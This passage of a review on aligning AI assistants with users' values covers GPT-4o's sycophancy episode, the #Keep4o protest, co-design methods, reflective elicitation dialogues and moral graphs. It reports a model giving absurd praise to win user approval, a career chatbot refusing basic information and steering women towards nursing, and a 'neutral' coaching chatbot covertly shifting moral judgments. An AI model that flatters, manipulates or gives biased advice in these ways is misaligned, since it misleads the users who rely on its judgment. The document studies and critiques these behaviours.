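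Soon after everyone had the update, people began sharing screenshots of the model's absurd praise. Users can mistake praise in a private conversation for a fair judgment, but it is harder to believe once they have seen strangers receive the same praise for terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to block future releases over problems of this kind, even if the A/B tests looked good.

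### The model that users wanted back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. The company reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, with the rate in its tests falling from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users were dismayed. They protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers would be able to use the old model again. (They were not asking for the April update, which had been gone for months, but for a later version that many people still found warmer than GPT-5.)

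Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found two main reasons for it. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had come to see it as a companion. Lai also found that being denied a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

Such posts come from people upset enough to write them, so they can't show how many users felt the same way. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But by then only subscribers could choose it. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

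In April OpenAI relied on users' thumbs-up ratings, and in August it took away GPT-4o, a model many of them were used to. It had to reverse both decisions. The first reversal seemed to show that the company should trust users' reactions less, and the second that it should trust them more, but the reactions were different kinds of evidence. People click thumbs up after a single answer, often within seconds, while many of those who protested in August had used GPT-4o for months and so knew much better what they were choosing.

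The model was also more likely to have produced their preference, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warmer model increased people's interest in AI companionship. Asking the protesters whether they endorsed their attachment would not settle the matter, since most would presumably have said yes. Asking them again six months after the model had gone might be more informative. But people get used to losses, and someone who no longer misses a companion could still be worse off without it.

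Part of the complaint is valid either way. A person can believe that companies should discourage dependence on chatbots and also that they should not remove a chatbot overnight from people who already depend on it. A company that intends its assistant to be like a trusted friend should not withdraw it without notice.

A week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If developers can separate warmth from flattery, they can satisfy much of the demand behind both episodes. Separating them may take deliberate effort, because Kirk and colleagues' technique for making a model warmer also made it more sycophantic.

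### Designing with users

Designers can try to find out what people value before they build anything, instead of waiting for complaints. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, combines three kinds of investigation. Designers first identify the people a system will affect, including those who never use it, such as the woman's friend, and the values at stake for them. They then study how people understand and act on those values, and which technical features support or obstruct them. Nguyen, for example, applied all three to chatbots for a high school environmental science course.

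*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2025) adapts the approach to chatbots. Its toolkit guides a chatbot's creators and its users through a workshop in which they jointly produce three records of the users' values that developers can build from. In one activity, participants act out conversations with the future chatbot and draw them as flowcharts.

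The researchers evaluated the toolkit through workshops, interviews and a survey that compared prototypes. According to the HIVE CAI Research Lab, which Sadek leads, users rated prototypes made with the toolkit as 50% better aligned with the creators' intended values than a control prototype, and 60% better aligned with the users' own values.

The first rating measures whether the creators' intentions reached the user, and the second measures whether those intentions were the right ones. A bank chatbot that discourages customers from closing their accounts might embody its creators' values perfectly and the customers' values hardly at all. The two ratings should be closer in a co-design workshop, because users help decide the intended values.

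It is unclear how much the toolkit contributed to these results. The lab reports the percentages without saying how many people gave the ratings, so their precision is unknown. The team originally planned for a professional designer to write the control alone. With that control, a better rating could simply reflect the benefit of involving users. Sadek later described the control as a prototype that people had also designed collaboratively but without the toolkit, which is a much fairer test of the toolkit itself. The workshops used a fictional case, so nobody was designing a chatbot that they would have to launch or rely on.

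### Finding values in real conversations

Researchers can also start from conversations that went wrong. In early 2024 a European public employment service launched a career-advice chatbot based on ChatGPT, and the public soon criticised it for false information and biased answers. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) analysed the chatbot's records from February and March 2024. They followed ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, an international standard for ethical system design, under which a system's features can uphold or undermine particular values.

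The researchers started with 16,908 sessions, many of them trivial or attempts to test the chatbot. After filtering, they selected 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as a health problem, a disability or money trouble. Four researchers examined the chatbot's 593 replies in these sessions for problems. They identified nine values and 32 ways in which the replies fell short of them.

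| Value | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Attentivity | Suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach |
| Helpfulness | Refused to give information about basic computer training |
| Coherence | Said "hello" in the middle of a conversation |
| Constructiveness | Did not mention how few people succeed as YouTubers |
| Courtesy | Addressed a teenager as "Dear Sir" |
| Prudence | Assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman |
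| Sensitivity | Sent someone with a minor health limitation to a disability organisation |
| Truthfulness | Gave networking advice to someone interested in information networks |
| Clarity | Asked an overwhelming number of follow-up questions |

Problems with attentivity were the most common, affecting 25.8% of replies, and problems with clarity were the least common, at 6.1%. A general standard such as "helpful, honest and harmless" would cover most of these faults but would give developers little idea of what to fix. Motnikar and colleagues point out that these faults need different remedies. Clearer instructions might stop the chatbot from calling teenagers "Sir", but if it gives a wrong address, the error may come from an outside database, which training the model would not correct.

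The analysis also broke down the public's main complaint, gender bias. To avoid it, the chatbot had to recognise when gender was relevant, give fitting advice, address people properly and remain consistent. A developer who treated bias as a single fault might correct how the chatbot addressed people but leave it steering women towards nursing.

But most of the nine values are qualities of a good conversation, not values in Schwartz's sense, and they reveal little about whether a user cares more about security or independence when she chooses a career. The researchers also judged the harm to users without asking them. They counted "It's never too late!" as misplaced optimism, though a 40-year-old hoping to retrain might have needed that encouragement. In the diary study by Arzberger and colleagues, by contrast, users decided for themselves what counted as a problem.

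The filtering may also have removed some of the most dissatisfied users, because it excluded people who sent only one message or restarted the conversation. The chatbot had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so comparing users' clicks with the researchers' judgments could show which problems users had noticed and, in particular, whether they gave a thumbs up to the replies that the researchers considered too optimistic.

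The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and newer models are much less likely to forget what someone said two messages earlier. Misplaced encouragement may be harder to get rid of, because users like it.

### From prototype to product

A prototype's good rating is most likely to carry over to the finished product if both use the same words. Designers could reasonably expect that of older chatbots, which followed a script. An assistant built on a language model writes new replies for every user, so people who approve of a sample conversation have approved only one of many possible conversations. Its behaviour can also change after launch when the developer updates the model.

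Ratings of sample conversations may also fail to reflect how people use the product, because a rater reads each conversation once and it is about someone else's problem. Even an accurate first impression can go out of date, as it did with the warmer models in Kirk's trial.

OpenAI's A/B test showed that testing the real product with real users does not solve the problem if the measure is wrong. Workshops have an advantage because participants can say what they want from a chatbot before its pleasing responses influence their answers.

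An employment service could test whether such workshops improve the final product by building two versions of its chatbot, one of them designed using a co-design toolkit, and randomly assigning each job seeker to one. Three months later, it would ask them whether they had followed the advice and whether it still seemed right for them. It could then check whether the version people had preferred as a prototype was also the one whose advice they stood by. Even if it was not, the workshops might still be worth holding because they can reveal faults early, when they are easier to fix.

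## Assistants that ask users to reflect

Written rules and design workshops settle most of an assistant's behaviour before anyone uses it. An assistant could also ask each user what matters to her, help her think about it, and adjust to her answer. Some of the earliest work on this idea concerns software for people who know they don't always do what they intend.

### Support for plans that people don't keep

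A behaviour support agent is a program that helps someone exercise, eat better or take medicine on time. Its users want help doing what they intend to do, so an agent that learned only from their behaviour would learn the habits they are trying to change. Holding them to the original plan can also go wrong. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, a user who asks for exercise reminders, gets bored with his schedule and keeps receiving reminders for it. If he skips a session, he may need encouragement, be ill or have changed his goal, and the agent can't distinguish these cases.

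Chen and colleagues propose that the agent should ask the user through an alignment dialogue, in which the two try to bring the agent's support into line with what the user needs or wants, or to keep it there. The conversation can stop at a practical fix, such as adding swimming to the schedule. If the problem lies deeper, the agent asks about the user's values and updates its model of the user so that it can handle similar situations better.

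The team showed six scenarios with sample dialogues to 13 people in two online focus groups. Participants liked agents that offered alternatives and explained their advice, but questions about values confused or annoyed them. One participant could not see why an agent would ask whether convenience was also important. Another said that a question weighing health against comfort "just gives me guilt". Participants often asked why the agent didn't simply learn from their behaviour, though some also disliked the idea of an app tracking them. Chen and colleagues suspect that users face a trade-off between privacy, effort and correct support, because an agent that neither tracks users nor asks them questions will have little information about them.

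These participants were reading an imaginary person's conversations. They experienced the awkwardness of the questions but didn't get better advice as a result, so they may have underrated dialogues that would have proved useful later.

### How to ask why

Some of the same researchers then tested how an agent should put such questions. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, asked 234 people to give a chatbot a health goal and three situations in which they might not stick to it. The chatbot picked one situation at random and asked about it in one of three ways:

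- **Open "why" questions.** What influenced your choice, why is it important to you, what feeling does it give you, and why is that?
- **Open questions on set topics.** Which social aspects, which circumstances and which personal values contributed to your choice?
- **Multiple choice.** The same three topics, with lists of answers to pick from.

The chatbot then summarised the person's reasons, and participants rated the summary, the conversation and their own feelings.

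| Average rating | Open "why" questions | Open questions on set topics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the conversation (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Authentic pride, a sense of accomplishment (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Completeness of the reasons (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy of the reasons (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |

People who were asked "why" questions found the conversation worse and felt less pride, perhaps because such questions sound like a demand for justification. Multiple choice left people feeling that the chatbot had missed some of their reasons. (The paper's conclusion attributes this to open questions, but its results show it for multiple choice.) Open questions on set topics avoided both problems. The differences were modest, roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the type of question had no clear effect on shame, guilt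 or accuracy.

Asking "why" repeatedly also became less effective. The first question drew new information from 83% of people and the fourth from only 27%. Asking about values by name didn't help much either. When the chatbot asked which personal values had contributed, 51% of answers contained something new and 30% of those answers were about values, so the question revealed a new value in about 15% of cases. "Why is it important to you?", which doesn't mention values, did so in about 14%.

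Participants described lapses they expected. Shame might matter more when people explain a lapse that has just happened. The chatbot also never used participants' answers to advise them. The experiment therefore shows which questions people find tolerable, but not which lead to better support.

### From a conversation to a personal reward model

To find out whether reflection helps a system predict what someone would approve of, researchers need to check its predictions against that person's judgments. Blair, Larson and Law did this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Instead of pooling many people's ratings, their system builds a personal reward model, which judges behaviour by one person's standards, in four steps:

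1. The user names a value, such as respect. The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows her a typical example from each. She says whether the agent is being respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others that she might consider. She says whether they matter to her. If this changes her view, she can go back and revise her explanations.
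3. The system asks her about the example it finds hardest to judge.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation along with a new example, and predicts whether she would call it respectful.

In the third step, the system compares the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|.

An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9. The system would ask about the second because it should learn more from the user's answer.

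The team tested this with 30 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first study, 21 of them judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, the other nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. After the dialogue, everyone judged 50 cases. The team trained the neural networks in the table on 30 of these and used the other 20 to test the predictions.

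| Basis for the predictions | Apple game | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own judgments | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's judgments | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time in either study. Reflection improved prediction accuracy by 9 percentage points in the apple game and 12 in the car dilemmas, though with nine people the second figure could plausibly be anything from 4 to 27. A personal model can be worth having when people disagree. In the apple game, their ideas of respect differed so much that only one pair used the same criteria, and the network trained on everyone's judgments did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car dilemmas, where pooling their judgments worked well.

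Blair and colleagues stress that their method needs only four to six examples from each person, but it takes more of that person's time than judging a larger set of examples. People judged 50 car dilemmas in about 12 minutes, so 30 would take about seven. The dialogue took 18 minutes and gave worse predictions. In the apple game, however, 16 minutes of dialogue gave better predictions than about eight minutes of judging. Reflection seems to be most useful where people mean different things by the same word, as they probably do with honesty.

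The gain doesn't show that participants came to understand their own values better. The version without reflection had less text about each person to work from, and a longer conversation of any kind might have helped. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer model might predict much more from the same conversations. Neither task resembles advising someone about a friendship, and the team leaves tests on language models' own behaviour to future work.

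### Turning an opinion into a value

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, uses reflection to find values for a model shared by all its users. Their method, moral graph elicitation, begins with a hard question for ChatGPT. In a trial with 500 Americans, participants could choose a question about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They then told a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

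Many participants start with a rule or a slogan, such as "abortion is murder". The chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It then asks what they, or the person they admire, pay attention to when making such a choice. It tries to leave out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for a place that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she cherishes.

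The chatbot turns the rest into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of what a person living by that value pays attention to. The participant can edit the card until she is satisfied. "Honesty" can produce several cards. One describes watching for ways the listener could misread you, and another describes checking whether your words feel true to yourself. The woman who cancelled the trip might have written different messages depending on her card, so an assistant would learn more from the card than it did from the word "honesty".

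Next, participants compare values. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows form the moral graph, and PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, identifies the top-ranked values. An arrow raises a value's rank more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to.

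The team hoped that this would let relevant experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. In the abortion case, women who had considered an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose to the top of the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

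Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a values card, and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. When the team showed people where their value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. The first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

These figures are good evidence that the chatbot didn't attribute values to people that they rejected. People who had started with ideological statements felt just as well represented as the rest. But participants answered straight after the process, so nobody knows how many would have kept the same card a week later. The wording of the fairness question may also have made answers more favourable. It showed each person's value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, so people could see that theirs wasn't ranked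 last.

The stories are a bigger worry, because the team instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants agreed so consistently that the graph contained only one small loop of circular judgments. That agreement may have come as much from the stories as from views the participants shared. The study could have tested this by giving half of them an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

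### Fewer questions or richer answers

The 2024 paper did not include a model trained on the graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train one and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the final report on that grant gives no findings. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three authors worked, did release *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model trained on artificial conversations about values. The paper left open whether people prefer an assistant trained this way, or endorse its advice later, and the question remains open.

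The theory has grown faster than the evidence. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for "thick models of value", which record why a person holds a value and how it relates to their other values. Like Zhi-Xuan's earlier work, the paper objects that a ranking of options leaves out a person's reasons. A written principle such as "be helpful" has a different weakness, because it doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

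Other researchers have tried to ask users for less information. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers, choosing questions by how much their answers should reveal and stopping when more would add little. On the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, using eight questions gave 94% of the improvement gained from using all of a person's answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and selects the values relevant to each request.

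Answering eight questions is much easier than completing a 16-minute dialogue, but the answers capture only what people say about their values in general. *VISTA* leaves open whether such a profile can guide a model through a concrete dilemma. The woman with two drafts had already told her assistant that honesty came first, but the choice between them depended on how much she had to tell this friend to be honest.

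### When the question supplies the answer

A system that helps people reflect has to suggest things they haven't thought of, and they may simply adopt its suggestions. In the apple game, several participants revised their idea of respect after the language model proposed new features. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may have been one. The revisions also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because participants judged the test cases after the dialogue. If the model suggested that respect includes picking up rubbish and the user agreed, her judgments would then be easier for the model to predict, because it had supplied part of her standard. Collecting some judgments before the dialogue and more a week afterwards would show how far this explains the 9-point gain.

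The problem gets worse as conversations get longer. Edelman and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to distinguish preferences users would have reported on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. Users could be satisfied in either case, so their satisfaction doesn't show which occurred.

A chatbot that asks gentle questions can still steer its users' moral judgments. In their persuasion experiment, Teng and colleagues told a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". To get someone to judge an act more severely, it was to use questions and comparisons to raise harms and neglected alternatives, without judging the person. This is close to what a reflective assistant would do, yet it moved people's moral ratings in a direction chosen in advance. In Rahman and colleagues' study, even a chatbot that acted as a thinking partner, with no such aim,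 briefly shifted users' value priorities.

Friends and counsellors also ask leading questions, and reflection without any new considerations would mostly repeat what a person already thinks. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that an assistant have no influence at all, but it can make its influence easier to see. It could mark which considerations came from the user and which it suggested, offer suggestions that support different conclusions, and later ask the user which considerations she still accepts. A values card is a good place to do this because she can read it and cross things out, which she can't do with the numbers inside a preference model.

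### Sixteen minutes of reflection

The dialogues in Blair's studies took 16 to 18 minutes on average, and moral graph elicitation typically took 15. Study participants have set that time aside, unlike someone who wants a message to send tonight. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) notes that current assistants often avoid follow-up questions to spare users the effort, but suggests they could ask more.

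As a rough calculation, suppose a long dialogue prevents nine mistakes in every 100 decisions, as the gain in the apple game suggests. If each mistake takes a minute to fix, the user would need about 180 decisions to recover the 16 minutes she spent on the dialogue. If each takes half an hour, she would need only six. These estimates are too high, because some of the 16 minutes went on explaining examples, which the simpler method also required. A long dialogue therefore makes little sense for choosing a restaurant, but it could be worthwhile for an assistant that will handle a user's correspondence for years, provided that her answers stay valid.

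Asking one question at the right moment would take less of the user's time. The assistant could have asked the woman whether being honest with her friend included saying why she had cancelled. She could have answered in seconds, and her answer would have ruled out one of the drafts. An assistant could use Blair's uncertainty score to choose when to ask, but this would miss the cases where it is confident and wrong. For example, if it had been sure she wanted the flattering draft, it would not have asked.

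People who skip the questions may be those who would benefit most from them. Someone writing to a former partner in anger is unlikely to want to stop and reflect, and may regret the message more than a calmer user would. The studies cannot show how common this is, because they measured people who had agreed to take part. A trial with ordinary users would have to offer reflection to a random half of them and include everyone who got the offer in the results, even those who skipped it.

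### Who can put it into words

A method that relies on conversation might best serve people who are good at talking about themselves, but the clearest evidence, from the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, shows a more complicated pattern.

| Average rating of the conversation (1 to 7) | High school education | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Open "why" questions | 4.43 | 4.02 |
| Open questions on set topics | 4.25 | 4.42 |
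| Multiple choice | 4.55 | 4.33 |

People without degrees rated the open "why" questions higher than graduates did. The format they liked least used academic-sounding terms, "social aspects" and "contextual aspects". So the wording may be a bigger obstacle than having to answer in their own words. However, only 17 people without degrees got the "why" questions, and they rated how the conversation felt, not how well the chatbot understood them.

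That 97% of participants arrived at a values card also suggests that most people can describe a value if a chatbot starts from a story or someone they admire. But an assistant may not be able to use the card to predict what the person would endorse. A dialogue also can't draw out reasons that a person doesn't have, and even in Blair's university sample, one participant settled several of the car dilemmas by "vibes".

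For such people, a system could infer values from choices instead of asking for explanations. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) had participants play a role-playing game about privacy and used a language model to infer their values from their play. A few days later, participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the model's predictions. In the lottery experiment, choices were usually a better guide than instructions, but not for everyone. An assistant could offer both methods and keep whichever better predicts a user's later judgments. The developer would have to check those predictions separately for fluent and less fluent writers, because a higher average could come entirely from the fluent group.
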